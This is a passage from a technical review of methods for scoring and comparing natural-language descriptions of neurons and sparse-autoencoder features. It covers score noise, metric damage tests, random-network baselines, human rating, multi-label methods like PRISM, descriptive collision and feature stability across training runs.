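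### Stable wording and stable scores

A description can stay nearly the same across draws while its simulation score varies widely. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the other two were nearly identical. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. After subtracting each draw's average, all the simulation scores except the 0.73 are within 0.1 of zero, so much of this range comes from the shared shift. Still, someone who made only one draw could have judged the description excellent or useless, depending on the draw.

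Labels can also change while scores stay fairly stable. One Apertus feature's label was "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, but it referred to physical properties and processes on C4, the attribution of statements or beliefs on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub code. The feature's simulation scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.82, so a stable score is poor evidence that the label is stable.

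Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar wording doesn't show that scores are reliable, and these cases support that conclusion. But their finding that descriptions stayed similar is weaker than it sounds. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. On Pythia, the average similarity across corpora was 0.84, where 1 means identical. Another Apertus feature averaged 0.81 even though its descriptions were about titles, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. Without a figure for descriptions of unrelated features, 0.84 doesn't establish that two descriptions mean the same thing.

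### How large a gap is large enough?

We cannot reliably rank two descriptions if redrawing the texts changes a score by more than the gap between them. On Pythia, one feature's detection score typically varied by about 0.05 between draws (one standard deviation). The difference between two scores from separate draws therefore varies by about 0.07, and a gap would need to be around 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. For simulation scores, which run from −1 to 1, the same calculation gives a gap of about 1. Some of this variation comes from the descriptions themselves, because the explainer wrote a new one for each draw.

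By this standard, the detection scores of 0.93 and 0.74 for the two descriptions of Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" feature are probably far enough apart to rank them, although the setup in that study was different. A gap of 0.02 would be meaningless with 20 texts per description, and detecting it would take about 1,000.

Scoring both descriptions on the same texts should take fewer texts, for the same reason that a paired comparison helped with "dog" and "pet". The shared shift cancels, and so does the effect of any text that is equally hard to judge under both descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't compare two descriptions on the same texts, so their results don't show how much smaller a score gap would be enough to rank them. A single score without repeated draws doesn't show this either.

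### Scores that miss an obvious error

A perfectly repeatable score still can't rank two descriptions if it doesn't change in response to the error that separates them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by introducing errors into correct labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed the concept label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test. They used real neurons from image and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly.

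The middle columns below show how each kind of damage changes the scores of an example neuron that fires on exactly the ten images, out of 10,000, that show its concept. Every score starts at 1. The last two columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Their names for precision and recall are again swapped relative to those here, and they call AUROC "inverse AUC".

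| Score | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled | Real neurons: fell when half removed | Real neurons: fell when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |

Precision can't detect a description that is too broad, and recall and AUROC barely change when a description is too narrow. Accuracy is poor at detecting either problem, for the same reason that it favoured "unicorn". The five scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced the random extra marks with real broader categories, which makes the test more relevant to rivals such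 as "dog" and "animal".

Correlation failed when they chose inputs as Bills and colleagues had, by mixing strongly activating text with random text. When they doubled the marks, the score fell for only 60% of neurons. If the description of a rare concept is twice as broad as it should be, it still matches very few random texts, so the test contains almost no examples of the error. Detection in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used ten top texts and ten random ones, so it probably has the same weakness. The most repeatable of the four scores may therefore be one of the worst at choosing between a narrow and a broad description.

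Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81, but correlation computed on the mixture of top and random inputs scored only 0.66. Most of the wrong descriptions in such a test are completely wrong, so even 0.88 is weak evidence that a score can rank two close descriptions. Passing the two damage tests is weak evidence too, since IoU and correlation both pass but still disagree about "dog" and "pet".

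### High scores from random networks

A description can also score well when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and earlier work on single-layer models had also found a clear difference.

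As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that ordinary random networks score well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, which lets an SAE find features that respond to particular words. The descriptions of these features may be accurate.

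The features themselves did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features tended to stay specific to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference because it measures only how well a description predicts where a feature fires.

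Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder change only a little, and trained the rest. The features scored about as well on interpretability as those of a fully trained SAE, with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This description sounds more like a learned concept than a single word does, but the underlying language model was presumably trained normally, so the concept may have come from there.

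Neither study compares two descriptions of one feature, so neither shows that scores rank rivals wrongly. They do rule out the common shortcut of treating a high score as evidence that the network learned the concept in the description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that such scores also mix the quality of the description with how interpretable the feature is. A score of 0.6 might mean a poor description of a simple feature or the best possible description of a messy one. Comparing two descriptions of the same feature avoids this problem.

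### What human raters add

People can check whether an image or text shows the described concept, so their ratings don't depend on a language model's reading of the description. In the past, raters mostly judged whether a description fitted a neuron's top images, which measures only precision. To calculate the correlation properly, researchers need a judgement for every image in the probing dataset. With 50,000 images, that costs about $600 per description.

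In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut the cost to about one-fortieth. Part of the saving comes from showing raters the most informative images, which reduces the number needed to about one-thirteenth. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, predicts which images show the concept. The procedure then samples an image more often when this prediction and the neuron's activation are both far from their averages, but a fifth of the sampling stays uniform in case SigLIP is wrong. An image that is 20 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts one-twentieth as much, so that the estimated score is not biased.

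The rest comes from a model of rater error. Comparing ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk with known image labels, the researchers estimated that raters were wrong 23% of the time. For a rare concept this is disastrous. If 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, a single rater will correctly mark about eight of them and wrongly mark about 228 others. Majority votes among three raters would still wrongly mark about 133. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present:

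P(present | y of m raters say yes) = π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ / [π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ʸ]

Here η is the error rate and π is the probability, before anyone has rated the image, that the concept is present. With η = 0.23 and π = 0.05, two yes votes out of three give a probability of only 0.15, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes votes give 0.66. π can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. This method needs about a third as many ratings for the same accuracy.

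The formula assumes that every rater is equally likely to be wrong about every image, and that their errors are independent. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports slightly worse results when the error rate was allowed to vary between images and concepts. This is reassuring for the average image but less so for close rivals, because the images that separate them are often ambiguous. If three raters all mistake a husky for a wolf, the formula treats their agreement as strong evidence that the image shows a wolf. The error rate also depends on the concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated it at 13% from five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard".

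The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, with descriptions from five methods. Three raters judged each of 180 images per description, which cost $2,160 in total instead of about $90,000. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* provided the best method, limited here to one concept per neuron, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. Raters often disagreed, and Fleiss' kappa (on the same scale as Cohen's) was 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other. More careful raters would help, since three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a separate test set, compared with 0.40 for the paid raters.

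Based on a trial with known labels, the researchers expected each estimated correlation to be off by 20% to 25% on average. For a correlation of 0.2, that is an error of 0.04 to 0.05, so human ratings at this price are too imprecise to rank two descriptions of one neuron whose correlations differ by 0.02.

Even averages over 100 neurons didn't always separate the best two methods. When π was the same for every image, Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect by 0.126 to 0.102 on one network (p = 0.06) and by 0.102 to 0.093 on the other (p = 0.43), but neither difference was statistically significant. Both became significant when π came from SigLIP. But Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so the SigLIP-based estimate may favour it. On the second network, its score rose from 0.10 to 0.25 when π came from SigLIP, while CLIP-Dissect's rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Replacing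 SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but the two models are too closely related for this to rule out bias.

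## What if several descriptions are true, or one description fits many features?

When two labels get similar scores, it may be that only one is right and the evidence doesn't show which, or that both are right. The first case is uncertainty, which better inputs can reduce. The second is plurality, and an accurate label has to name both concepts. A label can also fail because it describes many other features equally well.

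### Why votes can't separate uncertainty from plurality

Two invented units illustrate the problem. The first is a neuron in the chest X-ray model, and the second is a feature like the one that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles. Each unit fires on 400 inputs, and its two leading concepts are equally common in the probing dataset.

| | "Lung opacity" and "hospital markings" | "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" |
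|---|---|---|
| Firings that fit the first label | 380 | 190 |
| Firings that fit the second label | 380 | 190 |
| Firings that fit both | 370 | 0 |
| Firings that fit at least one | 390 | 380 |
| Votes in 100 resamples | about 50 each | about 50 each |

The votes are the same in both cases, but the counts are very different. Each X-ray label covers nearly all the firings alone, whereas the other two labels cover half each and need to be combined. Publishing these counts would take almost no extra work, since the scoring step already computes most of them. The counts show whether two labels cover the same firings or different ones. They don't show whether labels that cover the same firings are rivals, since "dog" and "pet" also overlap heavily and can both be true.

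In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about human raters. Even if raters never make mistakes, the answers they find reasonable can't be inferred from their votes unless the task has an option for every combination of answers, such as "both". For example, if raters must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic and they split evenly, half may consider only "yes" reasonable and half only "no", or they may all consider both answers reasonable and choose at random. Argmax is a forced choice of the same kind, and running it on 100 resamples doesn't add the missing option. The analogy is imperfect, because votes from resampling reflect chance variation in the inputs rather than differences of opinion.

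### Five labels for each neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that always gives a neuron or feature several labels. PRISM works as follows:

1. It runs text excerpts of 512 tokens through the model and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts it takes 1,000, spread evenly by rank, so that the sample isn't limited to the most extreme cases.
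2. A sentence encoder computes an embedding of each excerpt, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the excerpts into five groups with similar embeddings.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group, with the strongest tokens marked, and writes one label for the group.
4. The sentence encoder embeds the five labels too, and PRISM averages the similarity of the ten possible pairs. This average is the polysemanticity score. Confusingly, a low score means that the neuron is more polysemantic.

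OpenAI listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it might respond to only one concept. But PRISM gave it several labels, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns.

To test a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is AUROC, so 0.5 means the label's texts activate the neuron no more than random ones do. As sanity checks on the 60 GPT-2 XL neurons in their test, the researchers also had Gemini label groups of unrelated sentences and gave each neuron labels written for other neurons.

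| Labels | Best of five | Average of five | Gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Written for unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The neurons' own labels scored higher in both columns, so they contain real information about the neurons. But picking the best of five labels raises the score by 0.13 even when the labels belong to other neurons. Most of that gain is probably noise, because if the ten texts behave like independent draws, an irrelevant label's score has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the highest of five such scores will be about 0.11 above their average.

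*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* concludes that its descriptions are more accurate than Bills and colleagues' single labels, because its best labels scored 0.85 and the older labels scored 0.64 on the same neurons. But that comparison gives PRISM five attempts and the older method one. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as the older labels. Subtracting 0.13 from PRISM's best score to account for noise leaves 0.72, which is inside the 95% interval for the older labels (0.56 to 0.73). This correction is rough and may be too large, since scores near the top of the scale vary less. Choosing the best label with one batch of texts and scoring it with another would keep noise from inflating the score.

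PRISM did worse on other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, each feature's best label scored 0.71 on average, and the average across all labels was 0.52. For SAE features from Gemma 2, these scores were 0.54 and 0.43, while a rival method's single label scored 0.58. The 0.43 average is oddly low, which may be because the published formula gives no credit for ties, and a tie can occur when a sparse feature is inactive in both texts.

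The Llama results also show a weakness in the polysemanticity score. The five labels for a Llama neuron were often almost as dissimilar as five labels picked at random, which the researchers interpret as greater diversity. Yet the average label predicted the neuron's activations hardly better than chance. Five true descriptions of different triggers and five bad guesses would both produce a low similarity, so the score can't distinguish between them unless each label also passes its own test. The researchers report a high correlation between the score and a person's ratings, but that person was one of the researchers and rated six features.

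### Why five?

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so PRISM produces five labels even for a neuron with one trigger, and a reader has to notice that they repeat each other. This can work well, as it did for a neuron whose labels nearly all mentioned units of time. If a neuron has 20 triggers, some groups must mix several. The researchers chose five to balance coverage and readability, and left the effect of other numbers to future work.

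*DUNE* (2026), a method that splits neurons into more specific subunits, suggests that five may often be too few. It split three neurons of a small Gemma model into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. These counts aren't estimates of how many concepts each neuron has, because they depend on DUNE's settings and the paper shows labels for only four to eight subunits per neuron. More tellingly, one of the neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, although its original single description scored 0.93, so a high score doesn't show that a label is complete.

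The groups can also reflect the topics of the excerpts rather than what activates the neuron. PRISM sorts whole excerpts by meaning, so a neuron that fires on one common word could end up with groups about sport, cooking and law. The marked tokens may help Gemini identify the word despite this grouping. *NeuronScope* (2026) reduces the problem by breaking the activating text into smaller segments before grouping them, then revising the explanations based on the neuron's activations.

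### A weighted sum of concepts

PRISM's labels come from the top 1% of excerpts, but a neuron also affects the network on other inputs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured neurons' effects on ResNet-50 across the ImageNet validation images. The researchers set each neuron's activation to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

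| Most activating images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.03% has about nine times the average effect, but these images are so rare that they account for very little of the total. CLIP-Dissect normally bases its label on the top 100 images. The method could cause some of the spread, because zero may be an unusual value for an activation averaged over a whole image, and replacing an ordinary value with an unusual one can disturb the network. But this probably can't explain most of the remaining 98%.

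The proposed alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ × P(concept 2 | image) + …

SigLIP or human labels provide the probability that each concept is present in an image. A regression that favours few concepts selects candidates, and a search then adds them to the explanation one at a time. Each added concept must raise the explanation's correlation with the neuron's real activations by more than 0.02 on a separate set of images, and the limit is ten concepts. Explanations for ResNet-50's last hidden layer averaged 4.7 concepts.

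One neuron in that layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. Resampling wouldn't reveal them either, because nearly every resample would have snow at the top. "Snow" could therefore receive all 100 votes even though another description is also true.

On new images, linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.377, about twice the 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. Because another SigLIP model made the predictions from both kinds of label, the researchers repeated the test with CLIP. The gap narrowed but remained large, at 0.296 against 0.173. A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how closely the network's losses match the originals. A perfect description would score 1, and predicting the neuron's average every time would score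 0. Linear explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022, so even the longer descriptions capture little of what these neurons do.

A weighted sum suits the neuron that fires on 42% of dogs, 22% of other pets and 2% of everything else. Those rates are almost exactly 0.02, plus 0.20 if the image shows a pet, plus another 0.20 if the pet is a dog, so the explanation can include both concepts. But adding "dog" to "pet" raises the correlation by only 0.019, from 0.433 to 0.452. If a concept must raise the correlation by at least 0.02 to be included, the search would stop at "pet", and the published explanation would look like an ordinary single label. The threshold can therefore hide a near tie, just as argmax does.

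The weights can also be uncertain. When two concepts usually appear together, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. A sum that includes both "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" would therefore not show that the neuron responds to both.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead assign concepts to bands of activation. For each concept, they calculate a neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ on texts with that concept, and label the band from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. In one Llama neuron tested on news stories, texts near the middle of the technology band were about chips and processors, while those at its upper edge mixed technology with business. Suppressing a concept only within its band did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron.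 The bands were fairly distinct in the neurons most relevant to a concept but overlapped heavily in the least relevant ones. The texts came from datasets with a few fixed categories, and open-ended text would probably produce more overlap.

### One description for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the reverse problem, in which one description fits many features. McCann used labels that researchers had written by hand for SAE features in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels were published with Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Feature Circuits*. McCann reports 722 features after removing duplicates, but the totals for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and McCann mentions only one duplicate.

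The 722 features had 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features and "plural animate nouns" on 36. In all, 593 features (82%) shared their label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision.

To measure how well a label identifies a feature, McCann used entropy, which counts the yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one item from a set. Picking one of eight equally likely features takes three questions, or 3 bits. Suppose four of the eight are labelled "plural nouns", two are labelled "she", and the other two have labels of their own. Someone who knows that the label is "plural nouns" still needs 2 bits to find the feature, someone who knows that it is "she" needs 1, and the unique labels leave nothing to resolve. The average is 4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels supply the other 1.75. In general, the remaining uncertainty is

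H(F | A) = Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ, summed over all labels a

where N is the number of features and nₐ the number with label a. For the 722 features, full identification takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 and leave 2.85 unresolved, which is like having to choose among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 of the 2.85 bits.

McCann says that ignoring collisions inflates reported interpretability by about a third of the bits needed to identify a feature. This criticism assumes that a label's purpose is to identify a feature. A label can correctly predict when a feature fires even if it also fits other features, just as "oak" correctly describes many trees.

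### Objections to the count

A network may represent the same concept in several layers, perhaps because one layer passes it on to the next. These features should share a label, and anyone who looks one up already knows its layer. McCann acknowledges that some collisions are harmless for this reason, but the 2.85 bits are calculated without regard to location.

The published counts can be used for a rough correction. The 15 most common labels account for 2.22 of the 2.85 bits. McCann lists how many sites each label covers, where a site is one component of one layer, such as its attention output. If each label's features were spread evenly over its sites, knowing the site would reduce the 2.22 bits to 0.84. An even spread is the most favourable case, so the true figure is between 0.84 and 2.22. Location could therefore resolve more than half of the ambiguity in these labels, but not all of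 it. "Plural nouns" covers 18 sites, with an average of more than five features at each. All ten features labelled "she" are at a single site, as are all nine labelled "he".

The choice of features is a more serious objection. Marks and colleagues looked for features that affect particular behaviours, including whether a model continues "The parents" with "is" or "are". A search for the causes of subject–verb agreement will find many features for plural nouns. The researchers also removed signs of gender from a classifier meant to identify professions, which may explain "she" and "he". A random sample of features would probably have more varied labels, so the 82% shouldn't be treated as an estimate for SAEs in general.

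The labels were also short, averaging three words, and the annotators added notes to 70 features, sometimes with details missing from the label. Notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages, all of which McCann's count leaves out. McCann expects automated labels to collide even more but did not test this. Exact repetition may well be rarer among the longer sentences that explainers write, but the problem could remain, because two differently worded sentences can each be true of both features. Even in the human data, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels.

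*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), suggests another reason for shared labels. They found that when a concept varies along a scale or cycle, such as years or days of the week, SAEs use many features, each covering a small and partly overlapping part of the range. No single feature represents the whole concept. The label "years" would be true of every feature in the group but would not tell them apart. The experts who used DECODE likewise found pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily.

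Whether a shared label causes trouble depends on how someone uses it. When Marks and colleagues removed the features they judged irrelevant to profession, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They didn't need to tell one gender feature from another, because they wanted to remove all of them. But someone who switches off one "she" feature and assumes that the model no longer represents "she" could be badly wrong, because other features may share that label.

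### Scoring a label against the neighbours

Ordinary detection tests rarely expose collisions, because most of the inactive texts are unrelated to the feature. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with the ones most like it:

1. Find the eight features whose firings overlap most with the feature's own. The measure is the Jaccard index, which is IoU calculated over texts.
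2. For each neighbour, choose four pairs of texts. In every pair, the feature fires on one text and not the other, and the neighbour does the opposite.
3. Give a language model the feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the right text.

If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the model can only guess, and the score should be about 0.5. A label such as "plural nouns in algebra" could score higher if it captured a real difference between the features. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so the score for "plural nouns" would be lower if the model often gave both texts the same probability. Counting each tie as half would fix this.

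McCann hasn't run the test, so we don't know how well typical labels would do. With 32 pairs, the score of a label that gives no help would have a standard error of about 0.09, too large to separate 0.5 from 0.6 reliably. McCann estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. But 32 pairs require 64 judgements, only about three times as many as a detection test with 20 texts, so doubling the number of pairs would be practical.

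The choice of neighbours also matters. If they include a feature for the same concept in the next layer, the few texts on which the two features differ may reflect minor quirks, and a good label will score badly. Comparing features within one layer would avoid this.

A proposal that takes less compute divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009. But this penalty is easy to evade, because rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" makes it unique without adding information. As with Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, uniqueness alone is little evidence that a label is informative.

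### Does the feature exist in the next training run?

All these methods assume a fixed feature to describe. But an SAE starts training from random values, and different starting values can lead to different features. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs differing only in their starting values shared as few as 30% of their features.

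Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear in other SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They took one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's decoder vector. A feature's reappearance probability is the fraction of the 95 SAEs that contained a match.

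The average was about 0.75, but most features were near one end of the scale or the other. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The type of SAE made a larger difference. In an older design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but that design reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

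An automated explainer described stable and unstable features differently. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, with labels such as 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words'. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or meanings, such as "words related to peace and calmness". Among descriptions with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%.

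GPT-5 could often tell stable features from unstable ones by their descriptions alone. After seeing 100 labelled examples, it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. The test left out all features between the two extremes, and half of the features it used were unstable. In the SAE itself, stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. At that ratio, if GPT-5 were right 88% of the time about each group, only about 58% of the features it called unstable would be unstable. A description about spelling is a reason to check a feature's stability, but it isn't enough to conclude that the feature is unstable.

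High detection scores also can't replace checking whether features reappear across SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia, but few features were stable. Checking for reappearance therefore reveals a failure that ordinary scores miss. It takes a lot of compute because it requires training many SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* investigates whether a classifier trained on one model can predict stability in others.

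An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual features differ. Each SAE may divide that shared region along different directions. In a simulation, the researchers built 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

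For features of this kind, a label describes one of several possible ways to divide the region, and another training run would produce different features to label. These features also matter less to the model on average. Removing unstable features harmed its predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though unstable features fire only about 2.4 times less often. Gerasimov and colleagues compared descriptions of stable and unstable features, but did not compare descriptions of the same feature across runs, so a feature could reappear in all 95 SAEs and still get a different label in some of them.

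## Which further tests can separate rival descriptions?

Two rival descriptions usually both fit a neuron's strongest examples, because they were chosen to fit them during labelling. Separating them requires inputs that fit one description but not the other, since more examples that fit both can't show which is better.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

For "dog" and "pet", these inputs are the 300 pictures of other pets. If the neuron detected only dogs, other pets would activate it at the background rate of 2%, or about 6 times. If it responded equally to all pets, they would activate it at the average rate for pets, 35%, or about 105 times. They actually activate it 65 times, too far from either prediction to be due to chance. This rules out both labels as complete descriptions and supports the graded description given earlier, "pets, especially dogs". This test uses only 300 of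 the 10,000 images, although the full set was too small to show which label has the higher IoU.

A test on new images could be even smaller if it used only pictures of pets other than dogs. Among 100 such pictures, "dog" predicts 2 firings, "pet" predicts 35 and the graded description predicts 22. A random sample of 100 images from the original mix would contain only about three such pictures. The new pictures should include several kinds of pet, because if all 65 firings came from cats, "dogs and some cats" would be a better description than "pets, especially dogs".

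Scoring descriptions on top-activating and random texts rarely tests the inputs on which rival descriptions disagree. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random texts will expose the error only about 0.5% of the time. If a tester instead writes equal numbers of texts for each year, half of them will expose it.

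The researchers ran this kind of test on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and judged whether text that activated the neuron fitted the description. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that should have activated them, and only 50% of the activating text fitted the description. These descriptions were among the best-scoring available, so doubtful cases still need to be tested even when a description has a high simulation score.

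### Lookalikes that leave the neuron quiet

Often nobody knows the rival descriptions in advance. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find revealing images without them. For each of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, the method finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. For one SAE feature, nearly all the strongest-activating images showed spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The similar images that activated it less showed spiders and insects without webs, which suggested that "spider web" was the better label.

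One of the two uses of the lookalikes is to show both sets of images to a model that can read pictures and ask what only the first set has in common. Across 200 features with three labels each, this raised the average number of different labels from 390 to 529. More variety alone is weak evidence, but the labels also predicted activations significantly better with all but one of the models tested.

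The other way is to remove what the two images share before choosing a label. If a is the CLIP vector of a strong image and b is the vector of its lookalike, both with length 1, the adjusted vector is

v = a − γ(a · b)b

where γ sets how much to remove, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything that points in the lookalike's direction. Suppose that "web" and "spider" are perpendicular directions, that the strong image is 0.6 web and 0.8 spider, and that the lookalike is pure spider. With γ = 0, "spider" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, "web" wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and with γ = 1 nothing of "spider" remains.

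Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating images from each one and measuring the neuron's average activation as a share of its maximum on the probing dataset. For ResNet-50, the average was 34% with full removal, 31% with CLIP-Dissect and 28% with SemanticLens, the method they extended. But linear explanations did best at predicting activations across ordinary images, so the lookalikes seem to help most with describing what activates a neuron strongly.

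Removing too much can also cause errors. For a feature that responds to elephants, the lookalikes were other animals from the same habitat. Full removal took away much of what "elephant" means and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. Partial removal (γ = 0.5) produced "African elephant". The same problem affected a network trained on skin images, where the strong images and their lookalikes had an average similarity of 0.96. With only the original list of labels, full removal did worse than SemanticLens. After the researchers added labels written with the help of lookalikes, full removal did slightly better than SemanticLens, but γ = 0.5 gave the best result of any method.

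The dog and pet neuron would probably cause the same kind of problem. It does not activate on 350 of the 600 dogs, so the non-activating image most similar to a dog that activates it is likely to be another dog, and the subtraction would remove "dog". Once the rival descriptions are known, it is safer to choose images that fit only one of them.

Delisle and Tan apply a similar idea to text. They test each feature's description on random texts that don't activate the feature, and on up to 50 others that don't activate it but do activate a feature with a similar decoder vector. McCann's discrimination scoring also uses neighbouring features, but it is meant to reveal labels that fit both a feature and its neighbour.

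The closest comparison for a picture is the same picture with one thing removed. *LINE* makes such pairs with an image-editing model. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train and kept the rest of the scene, the activation of the neuron with that label fell almost to zero. The same kind of edit could separate "lung opacity" from "hospital markings", since the original X-rays rarely show one without the other. However, the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so a surprising activation is not always evidence against the label.

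### Inputs made from a description

Researchers can also generate test inputs from the label. *CoSy* gives the label to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary photographs. It reports AUROC and the difference in average activation, in standard deviations of the activations on the photographs. For output neurons whose class is known, the correct label had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49.

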